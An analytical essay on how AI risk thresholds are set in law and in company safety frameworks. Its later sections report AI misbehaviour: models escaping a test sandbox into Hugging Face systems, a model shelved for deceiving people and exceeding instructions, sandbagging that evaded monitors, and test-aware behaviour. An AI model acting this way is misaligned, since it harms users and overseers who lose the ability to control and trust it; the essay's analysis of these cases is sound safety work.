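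Both methods need many uncertain inputs, and most existing models treat these as independent. Jackson and colleagues say this is rarely justified. Five inputs form ten pairs that might be related, and ten inputs form 45. The biological example above also assumes independence, although groups that share a supplier or a recipe would tend to succeed or fail together. Jackson and colleagues also found that existing thresholds mostly use phrases such as "meaningful uplift", which identify the right worry but aren't precise enough for two testers to reach the same verdict.

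### Catastrophic harm in California and New York law

Two American states have set numerical thresholds for catastrophic harm. California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident of certain kinds, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The federal FRONTIER Act defines it in much the same way.

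New York's RAISE Act now uses this definition too. The first version covered "critical harms" to 100 or more people, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amended text from the New York State Senate lowers the threshold to more than 50 and adds that a fall in a company's share value doesn't count as property damage. California's threshold also fell, from more than 100 in an earlier draft, according to a California State Assembly committee's analysis. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, as Pozza, Scott and White noted in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

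These figures set how severe an incident must be for the laws to cover the risk of it. Neither statute gives a probability at which that risk becomes "material", so one developer might apply the word to a 1 in 1,000 chance while another ignores anything below 1 in 20. The laws require large developers to publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Developers write their own frameworks, but in New York a developer that breaks its published framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

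Jackson and colleagues describe both laws as part of a shift to enforceable red lines based on measurable risk. This description is generous because the laws measure only severity, while risk also depends on probability. Lowering the threshold from 100 people to 50 made more dangers reportable but did not change how acceptable any of them were.

The definition also treats all catastrophes above its threshold the same. A cyberattack that destroys $1.1 billion of property and a pandemic that kills ten million people both count as catastrophic. A developer following the engineers' approach would accept only a much lower probability of the pandemic.

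### Twenty expected deaths a year

Suppose the assistant gives each of its 20 million users a one-in-a-million chance of dying in a given year. For each person, that risk is at the boundary below which Britain's HSE calls a risk broadly acceptable. Koessler and colleagues found that many other regulators use the same figure, often apparently because they copied it from one another. Across all the users, though, this risk comes to 20 expected deaths a year.

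HSE's separate limit for major accidents doesn't apply, because the 20 people die in different homes on different days. That limit allows one industrial site an accident that kills 50 people once in 5,000 years, or about 0.01 expected deaths a year. The assistant's 20 deaths a year are 2,000 times as many. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the assistant has 20 million users, far more people than a chemical plant puts at risk, but it shows how much the acceptability of a risk can depend on whether the deaths happen together.

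Someone who thinks in terms of rights will prefer to count harm per person. Nobody faces more than a tiny risk, and the total is large only because so many people find the assistant useful. A limit on the total would also be easy to get around. If 20 companies each served a million people with the same assistant, each company would expect one death a year, but the expected total would still be 20.

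The total number of deaths still matters when deciding how much effort safety deserves. HSE's guidance for chemical sites once valued preventing a death at about £1.65 million. A safeguard that halved the deaths the assistant causes would be worth £16.5 million a year at that value, even though it would change each user's risk by only one in two million. A company that looked only at individual risk would see no reason to buy it. So it makes sense to use individual risk to check that nobody bears too much, and the total to decide how hard the company must keep working to reduce deaths. Neither number alone is enough to justify withdrawing the assistant. If its users moved to a rival that was twice as dangerous, 40 people a year would die instead of 20.

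A limit on the total should also apply to the expected number of deaths, not the number in a particular year. If the true average is 20 a year and the deaths are independent, more than 20 people will die in about 44% of years, so a regulator who withdrew the assistant after a year with 23 deaths might be reacting to chance.

The average of one in a million may also hide a much greater danger to a few people. Suppose that all 20 deaths occur among the 1% of users who are in a mental health crisis or take several medicines at once. That is 200,000 people, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, which is HSE's upper limit for a risk imposed on the public. That limit is relevant even though users choose the assistant, because a person in crisis is not choosing in the way a skier does. American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits where the people at risk are in schools, hospitals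 or prisons, according to Koessler and colleagues. The company could similarly set a separate limit for its most vulnerable users.

### How benefits enter

Suppose that the assistant also saves 60 people a year by telling them that their chest pain needs an ambulance, so that on balance it saves 40 lives. That is a strong reason not to withdraw it, but it doesn't excuse leaving out a cheap safeguard that would prevent ten of the deaths without affecting the rescues. It also matters who is saved and who dies. If the people it saves are mostly in their seventies and the people who die are mostly distressed teenagers, the teenagers' parents will not accept the net figure as an answer.

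A threshold can account for benefits by allowing more risk where the benefit is greater. Shipping regulators worked out how much benefit should accompany each expected death by looking at aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record. They used company revenue to measure the benefit. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue would leave out many benefits, such as basic scientific discoveries. It would also leave out the ambulance calls, since people pay the same subscription whether or not the assistant saves their life.

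The Berkeley group say that no benefit could justify accepting an intolerable risk. Below that level, they want regulators to give guidance on weighing risks against benefits. Their refusal to weigh benefits against intolerable risks is easier to defend for an engineered pandemic than for some of the other dangers on their list, which includes misinformation and job losses. It also fits poorly with their wide safety margins. The further below the real danger a company sets its threshold, the more likely it is that a model over the threshold would have done more good than harm.

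Combining different risks raises a similar problem. A model might slightly increase the risk of fraud and greatly reduce the risk of medical error. Some engineering standards let a company increase one risk if it reduces others by at least as much. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that AI companies mostly judge each risk separately and seldom explain how they reach an overall verdict. It remains unsettled whether one unacceptable risk should be enough to reject a model. It probably should be when the people harmed are not the people who benefit, because a patient's better diagnosis does not compensate a stranger who loses her savings to fraud.

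### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a system adds beyond what would exist without it. If a model only repeats what is in any chemistry textbook, withholding it will not stop a poisoner, so it seems odd to blame the model for the whole danger of poisoning. Koessler and colleagues point out that the increase should be measured in absolute terms. In their example, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill thousands more people a year in the United States alone, while a 5% rise in deaths from sharks would kill fewer than one more person a year worldwide.

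The result depends on what "without the system" means. Ziosi and colleagues found developers comparing their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or their competitors' models. Suppose that a new model would bring the yearly chance of a successful biological attack to 2.1%, and that the limit is an increase of half a percentage point. The model would exceed the limit only if the chance without it were below 1.6%, which could depend on the comparison chosen.

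| Baseline | Yearly chance of an attack | Increase from the new model | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world before chatbots | 1.0% | 1.1 points | No |
| The company's previous model | 1.7% | 0.4 points | Yes |
| Competitors' current models | 2.0% | 0.1 points | Yes |

A company that can choose its baseline after seeing these numbers doesn't really have a limit.

Comparing each model with competitors' models also lets small increases in risk accumulate. Suppose the industry releases 20 important models a year, and each adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk from earlier ones. Every release passes easily, but after a year the risk has risen by two points, four times the limit, without any company violating its own policy. Ziosi and colleagues report that researchers call this the "boiling frog" problem. It gets worse if companies count models that their rivals haven't released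 yet. Each company could then argue that its own model will soon make no difference, and would behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

The Berkeley group calls this a slippery slope, especially for models with downloadable weights, which stay in the baseline permanently even if the comparison turns out to be wrong.

A principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the best existing ones, so the standard can only stay the same or improve. The AI version of this comparison becomes dangerous because it permits a small increase in risk each time, with the next increase measured from the new level.

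A fixed baseline would prevent this. California and New York have a partial one, because their laws exclude information publicly available in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer can't excuse dangerous advice by showing that a rival's chatbot gives it too. The baseline will still drift as people post chatbot-written text on ordinary websites.

Estimating what would happen without AI is also getting harder. Jackson and colleagues expect reliable data on unassisted attacks to become scarce as criminals use AI in ways that investigators don't notice. Researchers may then have to recreate the baseline by recruiting volunteers to attempt tasks without a model. Even with a perfect baseline, someone would have to decide how to divide the permitted increase among companies. If society accepts an increase of one percentage point from all AI systems together,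 the first company to release a model has no obvious right to all of it.

### Harms that resist counting

Discrimination can be partly measured. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* mentions a rule of thumb that compares how often two groups get a good outcome and treats a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 as showing little disparity. If a hiring program shortlists 30% of men and 25% of women, the ratio is 0.83, so the program passes.

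Suppose, however, that half of the women are over 40, and that the program shortlists 31% of the younger women but 19% of the older ones. The overall rate for women is still 25%, but the ratio of the older women's rate to the men's is 0.63. The Berkeley recommendations warn that the measure means little unless evaluators also look at combinations of characteristics. With enough combinations, though, the groups become so small that some will fall outside the range by chance.

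A ratio also can't capture everything people object to. A woman whom the program rejects because of her age has a complaint even if the averages are perfect, just as a citizen has a complaint about political profiling however accurate it is. Ziosi and colleagues report that harms to fundamental rights are difficult to classify even with rough categories such as "low" and "high". For some of these harms, banning the act outright may work better than limiting the amount of harm.

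Dependence on a chatbot has no agreed unit. Hours of use may not track the harm, since a housebound user who talks to the assistant for four hours a day may be better off for it, while another who talks for one hour may have stopped calling his friends. The damage can also build up over many conversations that each look harmless or ambiguous. Ziosi and colleagues describe the case of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of separate chats with ChatGPT, which had given him harmful advice. They note that developers evaluate many of their controls on short interactions. A limit on the rate of bad answers could not detect this kind of danger, but a study that followed volunteers for six months might.

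In such cases a company could use the second form that Campos and colleagues propose, which limits the probability of a described outcome. For example, it might promise to restrict the assistant if there was more than a 5% chance that regular use was making teenagers measurably lonelier. That is vaguer than a limit on deaths, but researchers could still test it.

Job losses are even harder to treat as a property of one system. The Berkeley group proposes a threshold for systems that can displace a substantial number of jobs without adequate mitigations, such as a basic income, leaving large groups of people too poor to live. Whether a model meets that threshold depends as much on a country's welfare policy as on the model. The same system could be tolerable in Denmark but intolerable in a country without unemployment insurance, and its developer controls neither government. A number can still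 be useful as a warning, but Ziosi and colleagues caution that scores can suggest more precision than the evidence supports. Omitting these harms because they are hard to measure would be worse, since it would treat them as zero.

### How much risk people say they would accept

Surveys can ask people how much risk they would accept, as Fischhoff and Slovic did in Oregon in the 1970s. Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu did this for self-driving vehicles in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019). They gave 499 people scenarios with different rates of traffic deaths and asked whether the risk was acceptable, describing the vehicles as self-driving to some and as human-driven to others. Self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe as human drivers to be tolerable. Half of the respondents found the risk broadly acceptable only when it was about a hundredth of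 the current risk on the roads.

Those results don't transfer easily to a chatbot. Most people know roughly how dangerous driving is, but few could say how often a search engine or a friend gives fatal medical advice, so "five times as safe" has no clear meaning when applied to the assistant. As with the Oregon survey, people's answers may also differ from their behavior.

Expert surveys have focused more on the institutions that would set thresholds than on the level of risk at which to set them. In a 2024 survey by Risto Uuk and colleagues, which the Berkeley recommendations cite, between 51% and 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set thresholds for intolerable risk. Almost 97% thought it technically feasible to halt development or deployment immediately when a model crosses one. These results don't establish where the threshold should be, and AI experts have no special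 authority on how much danger other people should accept.

Public surveys could fill that gap, but the results would depend heavily on the wording. "A one-in-a-million chance of dying" and "20 deaths a year" describe the same assistant, and people who accept the first may well refuse the second. A fair survey would include both figures, who is most likely to die, and how many people the assistant saves.

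## Thresholds stated as capabilities

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, AI companies promised to set out in advance which risks from their models they would find intolerable. Most defined these thresholds by a model's capabilities. They could also have used a number of deaths, the probability of an attack, the safeguards around a model or the setting in which people use it, provided that somebody could tell whether a model had crossed a threshold.

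The companies also agreed to explain how they set their thresholds, to give examples, and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The pledge was voluntary, and nobody enforces it.

### Why ability stands in for risk

The harm that people do by misusing a model depends on how many of them try, how often the safeguards fail, how much the model improves their chances, and how much damage each success causes. Suppose that 1,000 people a year try to use a model to break into hospital computers. The safeguards stop 99% of them, and for the rest the model raises the chance of success from 1% to 11%. The expected number of extra break-ins is

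1,000 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 1 a year.

The developer has no good way to learn how many people will try to misuse a model, but it can test before release how much the model would help them. If the model gives no useful help, it adds no risk, whatever the other factors are. A low score on a good test is therefore strong evidence that the model won't add to that particular danger. A high score is much weaker evidence that it will, because that also depends on who uses the model.

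The computing power used in training is an even less direct measure of harm. Engineers estimate it by multiplying the number of adjustable values in the model by the number of text fragments it learns from, then multiplying by six. A model with 100 billion values that learns from 17 trillion fragments needs about 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. A company can calculate this figure before training begins, and an official can check it without testing the model.

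Thresholds based on computation become outdated because the same amount of computation produces more capable models every year. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example in which better methods triple training efficiency in a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ a year from now. A new model with that ability would fall below the proposed FRONTIER Act's threshold within a year and the EU's in a little over two.

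Developers can also make a model more capable after training by letting it work longer on each answer. A small model trained only on the genetic sequences of viruses could be more dangerous than a huge one trained on novels. The amount of computing power used in training is therefore a poor reason to reject a model, even if it works as a first filter.

### How three companies define and use their thresholds

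The version of Anthropic's policy in force since July 2026 has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known weapon. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. Another covers models with enough access and skill at subterfuge that they could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to a later catastrophe.

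The remaining threshold, for automated research, is the most precisely defined. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. That would mean two years of progress in one, so if the effective scale of models normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold.

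OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and sets two capability thresholds. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a "High" capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" capability as one that could open new routes to such harm. Under the framework, OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches Critical also needs adequate safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. A group of senior staff makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject.

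Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". The September 2025 version of its framework covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and models that might resist human control. The company also sets an alert below each level to give itself time to prepare. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the alert for cyberattacks, although Google judged that the model had not reached the level itself.

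| Company | What crossing a threshold requires | When the company would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Stronger security, monitoring and a published report on the risk, depending on the threshold | It promises to delay only in limited circumstances, such as when it is clearly ahead of competitors |
| OpenAI | Safeguards before release at High, and during development as well at Critical | Until it judges that the safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk |
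| Google DeepMind | Tighter security, and a safety case that the company accepts before general release | It may put release or development on hold |

In all three frameworks, the company that built the model decides whether its safeguards are good enough.

### The December 2025 assessment

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most companies also avoided committing to drastic steps, writing that they "may consider" a pause, and often left it unclear who could order one.

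Stelling and colleagues used demanding criteria, adapted from the risk management framework that Campos and Papadatos had helped to write. Both men also worked on the assessment. The criteria draw on methods from aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop them. The scores measure what companies put in writing, which may be better or worse than what they do. Still, a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, so most companies could have scored much higher by copying one another.

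### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In February 2026, less than three months later, Anthropic, the company with the best score, rewrote its framework. The original 2023 version committed it to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The new version replaced that commitment with plans that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its competitors do, and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't promise to follow alone.

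Anthropic's reason is that the total danger depends on several developers. If a careful company stops and the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections determine how fast AI advances, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

If five similar companies each account for a fifth of the risk, a pause by one removes at most a fifth, and less if its customers move to the other four. But all five can reason this way, and then none pauses, even if each would prefer that all did. This problem supports binding rules for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it wants. It gives weaker support for dropping the promise to pause before the problem had arisen, since a company that had publicly committed to pausing would have made it harder for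 others to call a pause unthinkable.

Anthropic kept a narrower commitment. It applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that meets the threshold for automated research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It also says it may pause in other cases.

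The change is hard to reconcile with the Seoul pledge, which Anthropic signed. Companies that signed it promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds, with no exception for what competitors might do. Anthropic could answer that the pledge let each company define its own thresholds, so it may count only the risk that its own model adds. But if each company limits only the risk it adds, the total can keep growing. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by requiring the board, and a trust that oversees the company's mission, to approve any risk report that relies heavily on comparisons with competitors, though this requirement doesn't cap the total risk.

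### Astra crosses OpenAI's highest threshold

OpenAI first had to apply its Critical level in the summer of 2026. Until then, the company had not specified which safeguards it would require at that level, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted of the 2025 revision.

On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. That doubt was enough for OpenAI to pause any internal work with the model that didn't meet stricter security rules. The company was also dealing with an accident, described in its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. During internal tests, other models had broken out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models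 for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains how the company reached its verdict. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers during training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public only that summer. All were in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it against a well-defended browser and operating system, and it produced a web page that could take control of the computer of anyone who opened it.

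OpenAI concluded on September 1 that Astra was Critical and released it two days later, 27 days after first raising the possibility. It judged that the new safeguards had reduced the risk enough. In tests where people tried to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. If an attacker's attempts were independent, eight of them would still give a better than even chance of getting past the model's own refusals:

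1 − 0.915⁸ ≈ 51%.

Attempts are not really independent, and OpenAI has other defences behind the refusals, including automatic filters and extra checks on suspicious accounts. It also initially restricted the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its limits would also block some legitimate work on fixing security holes.

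The threshold led OpenAI to delay training, tighten security and accept monitoring that it estimated would add about 20% to the cost of running the monitored models. But outsiders can't easily judge whether these changes were sufficient. The Michael Dukakis Institute praised how much OpenAI disclosed, but objected that the company had written the scale, set the threshold and done the assessment itself, so nobody can compare Astra's "Critical" with another developer's levels.

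### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Weeks later OpenAI did reject a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, for deceiving people and going beyond what users had asked. Capability tests don't measure such tendencies, only what a model can do when it tries.

Tendencies matter more as abilities grow. An assistant that exceeds its instructions may delete a few files if it can barely use a computer, but if it can defeat well-defended systems, it could do what OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face. A framework based only on ability would therefore have missed the reason for the year's clearest rejection. OpenAI seems to have reached a similar conclusion, since it had said in August that it needed a broader approach than its existing framework. On the day the news about GPT-6.1 Astra broke, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which makes safety cases an aim for training as well as release.

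### One model in two versions

On November 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to everyone and offered Claude Mythos 5.2 to approved organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research, the same arrangement it had used for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two new releases are the same underlying model, and that Fable has strong safeguards in those two fields. Both releases would therefore fall on the same side of a threshold set on the model's underlying ability.

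The arrangement depends on Fable's safeguards holding, because anyone who gets around them has, in effect, Mythos. The commentator Ben Thompson wrote in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* that Anthropic's cautious release of the earlier Fable 5 was justified, but that people had apparently got around its safeguards shortly after launch.

Anthropic's four thresholds also don't include one for cyberattacks, even though cyber ability is a main reason for restricting Mythos. To its credit, the company was stricter than its framework requires, but a reader of the framework could not have predicted the restriction.

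### Anthropic says it has met a threshold

The day after that release, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the amended filing for its stock market listing, in which the company said it based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". In the document that accompanied Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the filing concerns the direction of the company's research and the document concerns a single model.

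In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, the outside evaluator METR had already found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the early warning threshold. METR still agreed with Anthropic that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

Meeting the threshold didn't require Anthropic to stop training or selling models. Its own plan includes ambitious security projects, close monitoring of internal AI development, and independently reviewed risk reports. The industry-wide recommendation is far stricter. Developers would need a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state couldn't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model.

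On November 30, Anthropic delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Chief executive Dario Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the decision. The company's shares rose about 7% that morning, which is at least weak evidence that investors don't always punish delay.

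In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that halting AI development altogether would be neither possible nor desirable. He reasons that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that people would lose its benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He wants to slow progress instead, partly through a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself. An advantage of a waiting period is that anyone can tell whether a company has kept it.

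His critics are not persuaded. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic, some arguing that it has pushed the whole industry closer to AI that improves itself. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Their complaint is reasonable to the extent that Anthropic chose to delay, set the length of the delay, and can resume when it is satisfied with its own progress. The delay shows that a company can stop without a binding promise, but not that it would stop if a rival were about to overtake it.

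### Why abilities are hard to measure

Testers can wrongly conclude that a model lacks an ability because they didn't try hard enough to bring it out. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for getting the best performance from a model. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its tests before October 2024 left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. These techniques can make a large difference. For example, if a model solves a problem in 10% of attempts, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts and can check which answer works has about an 88% chance of getting a solution.

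Thorough elicitation can itself be dangerous, because a model may cause harm outside the test. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during tests that OpenAI ran with reduced safeguards to see the full extent of the models' abilities.

A model may also behave differently if it notices it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly had software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution until it was over. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) says its assessment is limited because models may recognise tests more often than the company believes and may have stronger hidden abilities. OpenAI found that when its researchers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade their monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught. The model was following instructions, so this doesn't show that it would hide its abilities unprompted, but it does weaken the evidence from any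 test the model seemed to fail.

Good behaviour in tests raises the same doubt. OpenAI gave its models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by breaking into nearby systems. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Astra's result could mean that it respects limits or that it recognised the trap. Testers need other evidence to tell which, such as the model's internal workings or its behaviour in ordinary use.

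An accurate test result can go out of date without any change to the model. Ziosi and colleagues note that a frontier system's capabilities depend on its instructions, its tools and the other software it works with. A model that fails to plan a chemical synthesis from memory may succeed a year later with a better search tool and a program that checks each step. If its weights are public, other people can also train it further, possibly without its developer ever knowing.

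### How wide the safety margin should be

Companies leave a safety margin because of these errors and because a model may improve between tests. Anthropic's early policy called for a sixfold buffer in effective scale between models its tests could clear and models with the dangerous ability. If effective scale grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's illustration, that buffer lasts about ten months. If progress is twice as fast, the buffer lasts about five months, and a company that tests every six months would discover the ability too late.

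Nobody knew how wide the buffer was. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that its methods couldn't predict the width with confidence, and that in one field the company had relied on observation and rough guesses. Its August 2026 risk report still lists sudden changes with scale among the factors that could make the assessment wrong.

A company can also leave a margin by acting on doubt. OpenAI tightened security when it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical, more than three weeks before it concluded that the model was. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and relied on more subjective judgement than it liked. It therefore published the kind of sabotage risk report it had promised for later models whether or not they crossed the threshold. Acting on doubt seems wiser than pretending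 to know the size of the buffer, as long as the precaution would do the company little harm if it proved unnecessary. That is true of extra monitoring but not of abandoning a finished model.

### When the limit catches the wrong systems

A wide safety margin will restrict some harmless systems. Suppose a power company wants to run a Critical-level model on an isolated network, where twelve vetted engineers would use it to find flaws in the company's own equipment. The model is as capable there as it would be in a criminal's hands, but the risk is far lower, and withholding it could leave the power grid easier to attack. A rule that rejected every model above the threshold would wrongly block this use. The company frameworks mostly avoid this mistake because their decisions also depend on safeguards and users, but this leaves much more to the developer's judgement.

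Capability limits also miss harm that requires little ability. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, objects that OpenAI's framework applies only to threats that the company has named and can measure. To be covered, a danger also has to be severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework in 2025 and now handles it through other policies. A flood of cheap, mediocre political messages might do a lot of damage even if no single message would impress a tester.

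A test for dangerous capabilities would not have helped the victims of the image editing that users did with Grok, because ordinary software could easily do the same editing. Nor would it help people whose welfare payments are wrongly stopped by a program, which may need nothing more advanced than a spreadsheet. A company could lower its thresholds enough to cover such systems, but they would then cover nearly every other system too.

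## Rejecting a system until it is shown to meet the threshold

Suppose a welfare office wants to buy a program that predicts which claimants are committing fraud and stops their payments. The office decides that the program may wrongly accuse at most one honest claimant in 10,000. The supplier has tested it only on old files from another country, so nobody knows whether it meets that limit. The office still has to decide whether to use the program in the meantime.

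The buyer could reject the program until the supplier shows that it meets the threshold. The supplier then has to produce the evidence, and it loses the sale if it can't. The buyer can reject the program without anyone first finding a wrongly accused claimant.

The office also has to choose a standard of proof, which is how convincing the evidence must be. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the system meets the threshold would require testing it on about 30,000 honest claimants without one wrong accusation. The threshold would be far easier to meet if the office accepted a plausible argument from the supplier's engineers. A politician who says that AI must be "proven safe" puts the burden of proof on developers but doesn't specify how safe the system must be or how convincing the proof must be.

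This rule differs from a permanent ban, which no evidence can lift. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in September 2026 would permanently ban superintelligence, according to MeriTalk. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* also describes a pause on advanced AI development, which would last until a new federal agency had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Developers couldn't end the pause with evidence. They would have to wait for the agency and then, presumably, satisfy its reviewers.

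The opposite rule permits a system until somebody shows that it is harmful. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), Anthropic gave American lawmakers a draft bill along these lines, which would limit government action against advanced models to imminent, catastrophic risks. The government would have to show that a model posed such a risk, and the model would stay on sale in the meantime.

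Organisations can adopt a default without noticing. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, object to checklists that developers use to confirm they have taken every step needed before release. They call this approach "deploy by default", and think it encourages people to dismiss concerns. They would rather ask whether a model is appropriate for the setting at all.

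### Why the developer should have to prove it

The usual argument starts from the fact that the developer holds the evidence. In September 2026 a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) told Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight into what these models can do". The coalition was lobbying for stricter rules, but its general point is hard to dispute. Only OpenAI could have discovered that GPT-6.1 Astra deceived people, because nobody else had the model.

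Outsiders can take years to find out what a developer could have checked at the start. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which the health technology company Epic released in 2017. Epic reported a score of 0.76 to 0.83 on a scale where 1 means the tool always ranks a patient who will develop sepsis above one who won't, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the tool. In 2021 independent researchers measured a score of 0.63, and Epic later stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version.

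Developers know less than others about some things, however, as a hospital knows more about its patients. A company that needs a favourable result also has a reason to design an easy test. The argument from evidence therefore supports making the developer open its records and pay for the tests, but not letting it judge whether its own system passes. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, recommended this approach to the US Senate. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to prove that a system was suitable for release, and independent auditors could prohibit the release if they found a serious enough risk.

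Another premise is that some harms can't be undone. A company can't recall model weights that thousands of people have downloaded. In the Netherlands, authorities using an algorithm wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud and left families with large debts. The prime minister and his cabinet eventually resigned, but this couldn't undo the years families had spent in debt.

Waiting usually leaves the option of releasing the system later. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that this flexibility has value, so somebody who expects to learn more soon should be more reluctant to take an irreversible step, even if they are not averse to risk. But delay can also cause irreversible harm, as when a patient dies for lack of a diagnosis that the system would have made. Irreversibility therefore favours waiting only where release would close off more than delay would.

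The remaining premise, that wrongly accepting a system is worse than wrongly rejecting one, is the weakest as a general claim. It is plausible for a model that might help someone start a pandemic. Neither mistake matters much for a holiday-planning app, and wrongly rejecting a program that spots strokes on brain scans might well be worse than wrongly accepting it. Anyone who wants to apply the rule to a class of systems has to defend this premise for that class.

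### The precautionary principle

Environmental lawyers have argued about a similar rule for decades. At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This version of the precautionary principle allows governments to act on incomplete evidence, but it does not specify who must prove what.

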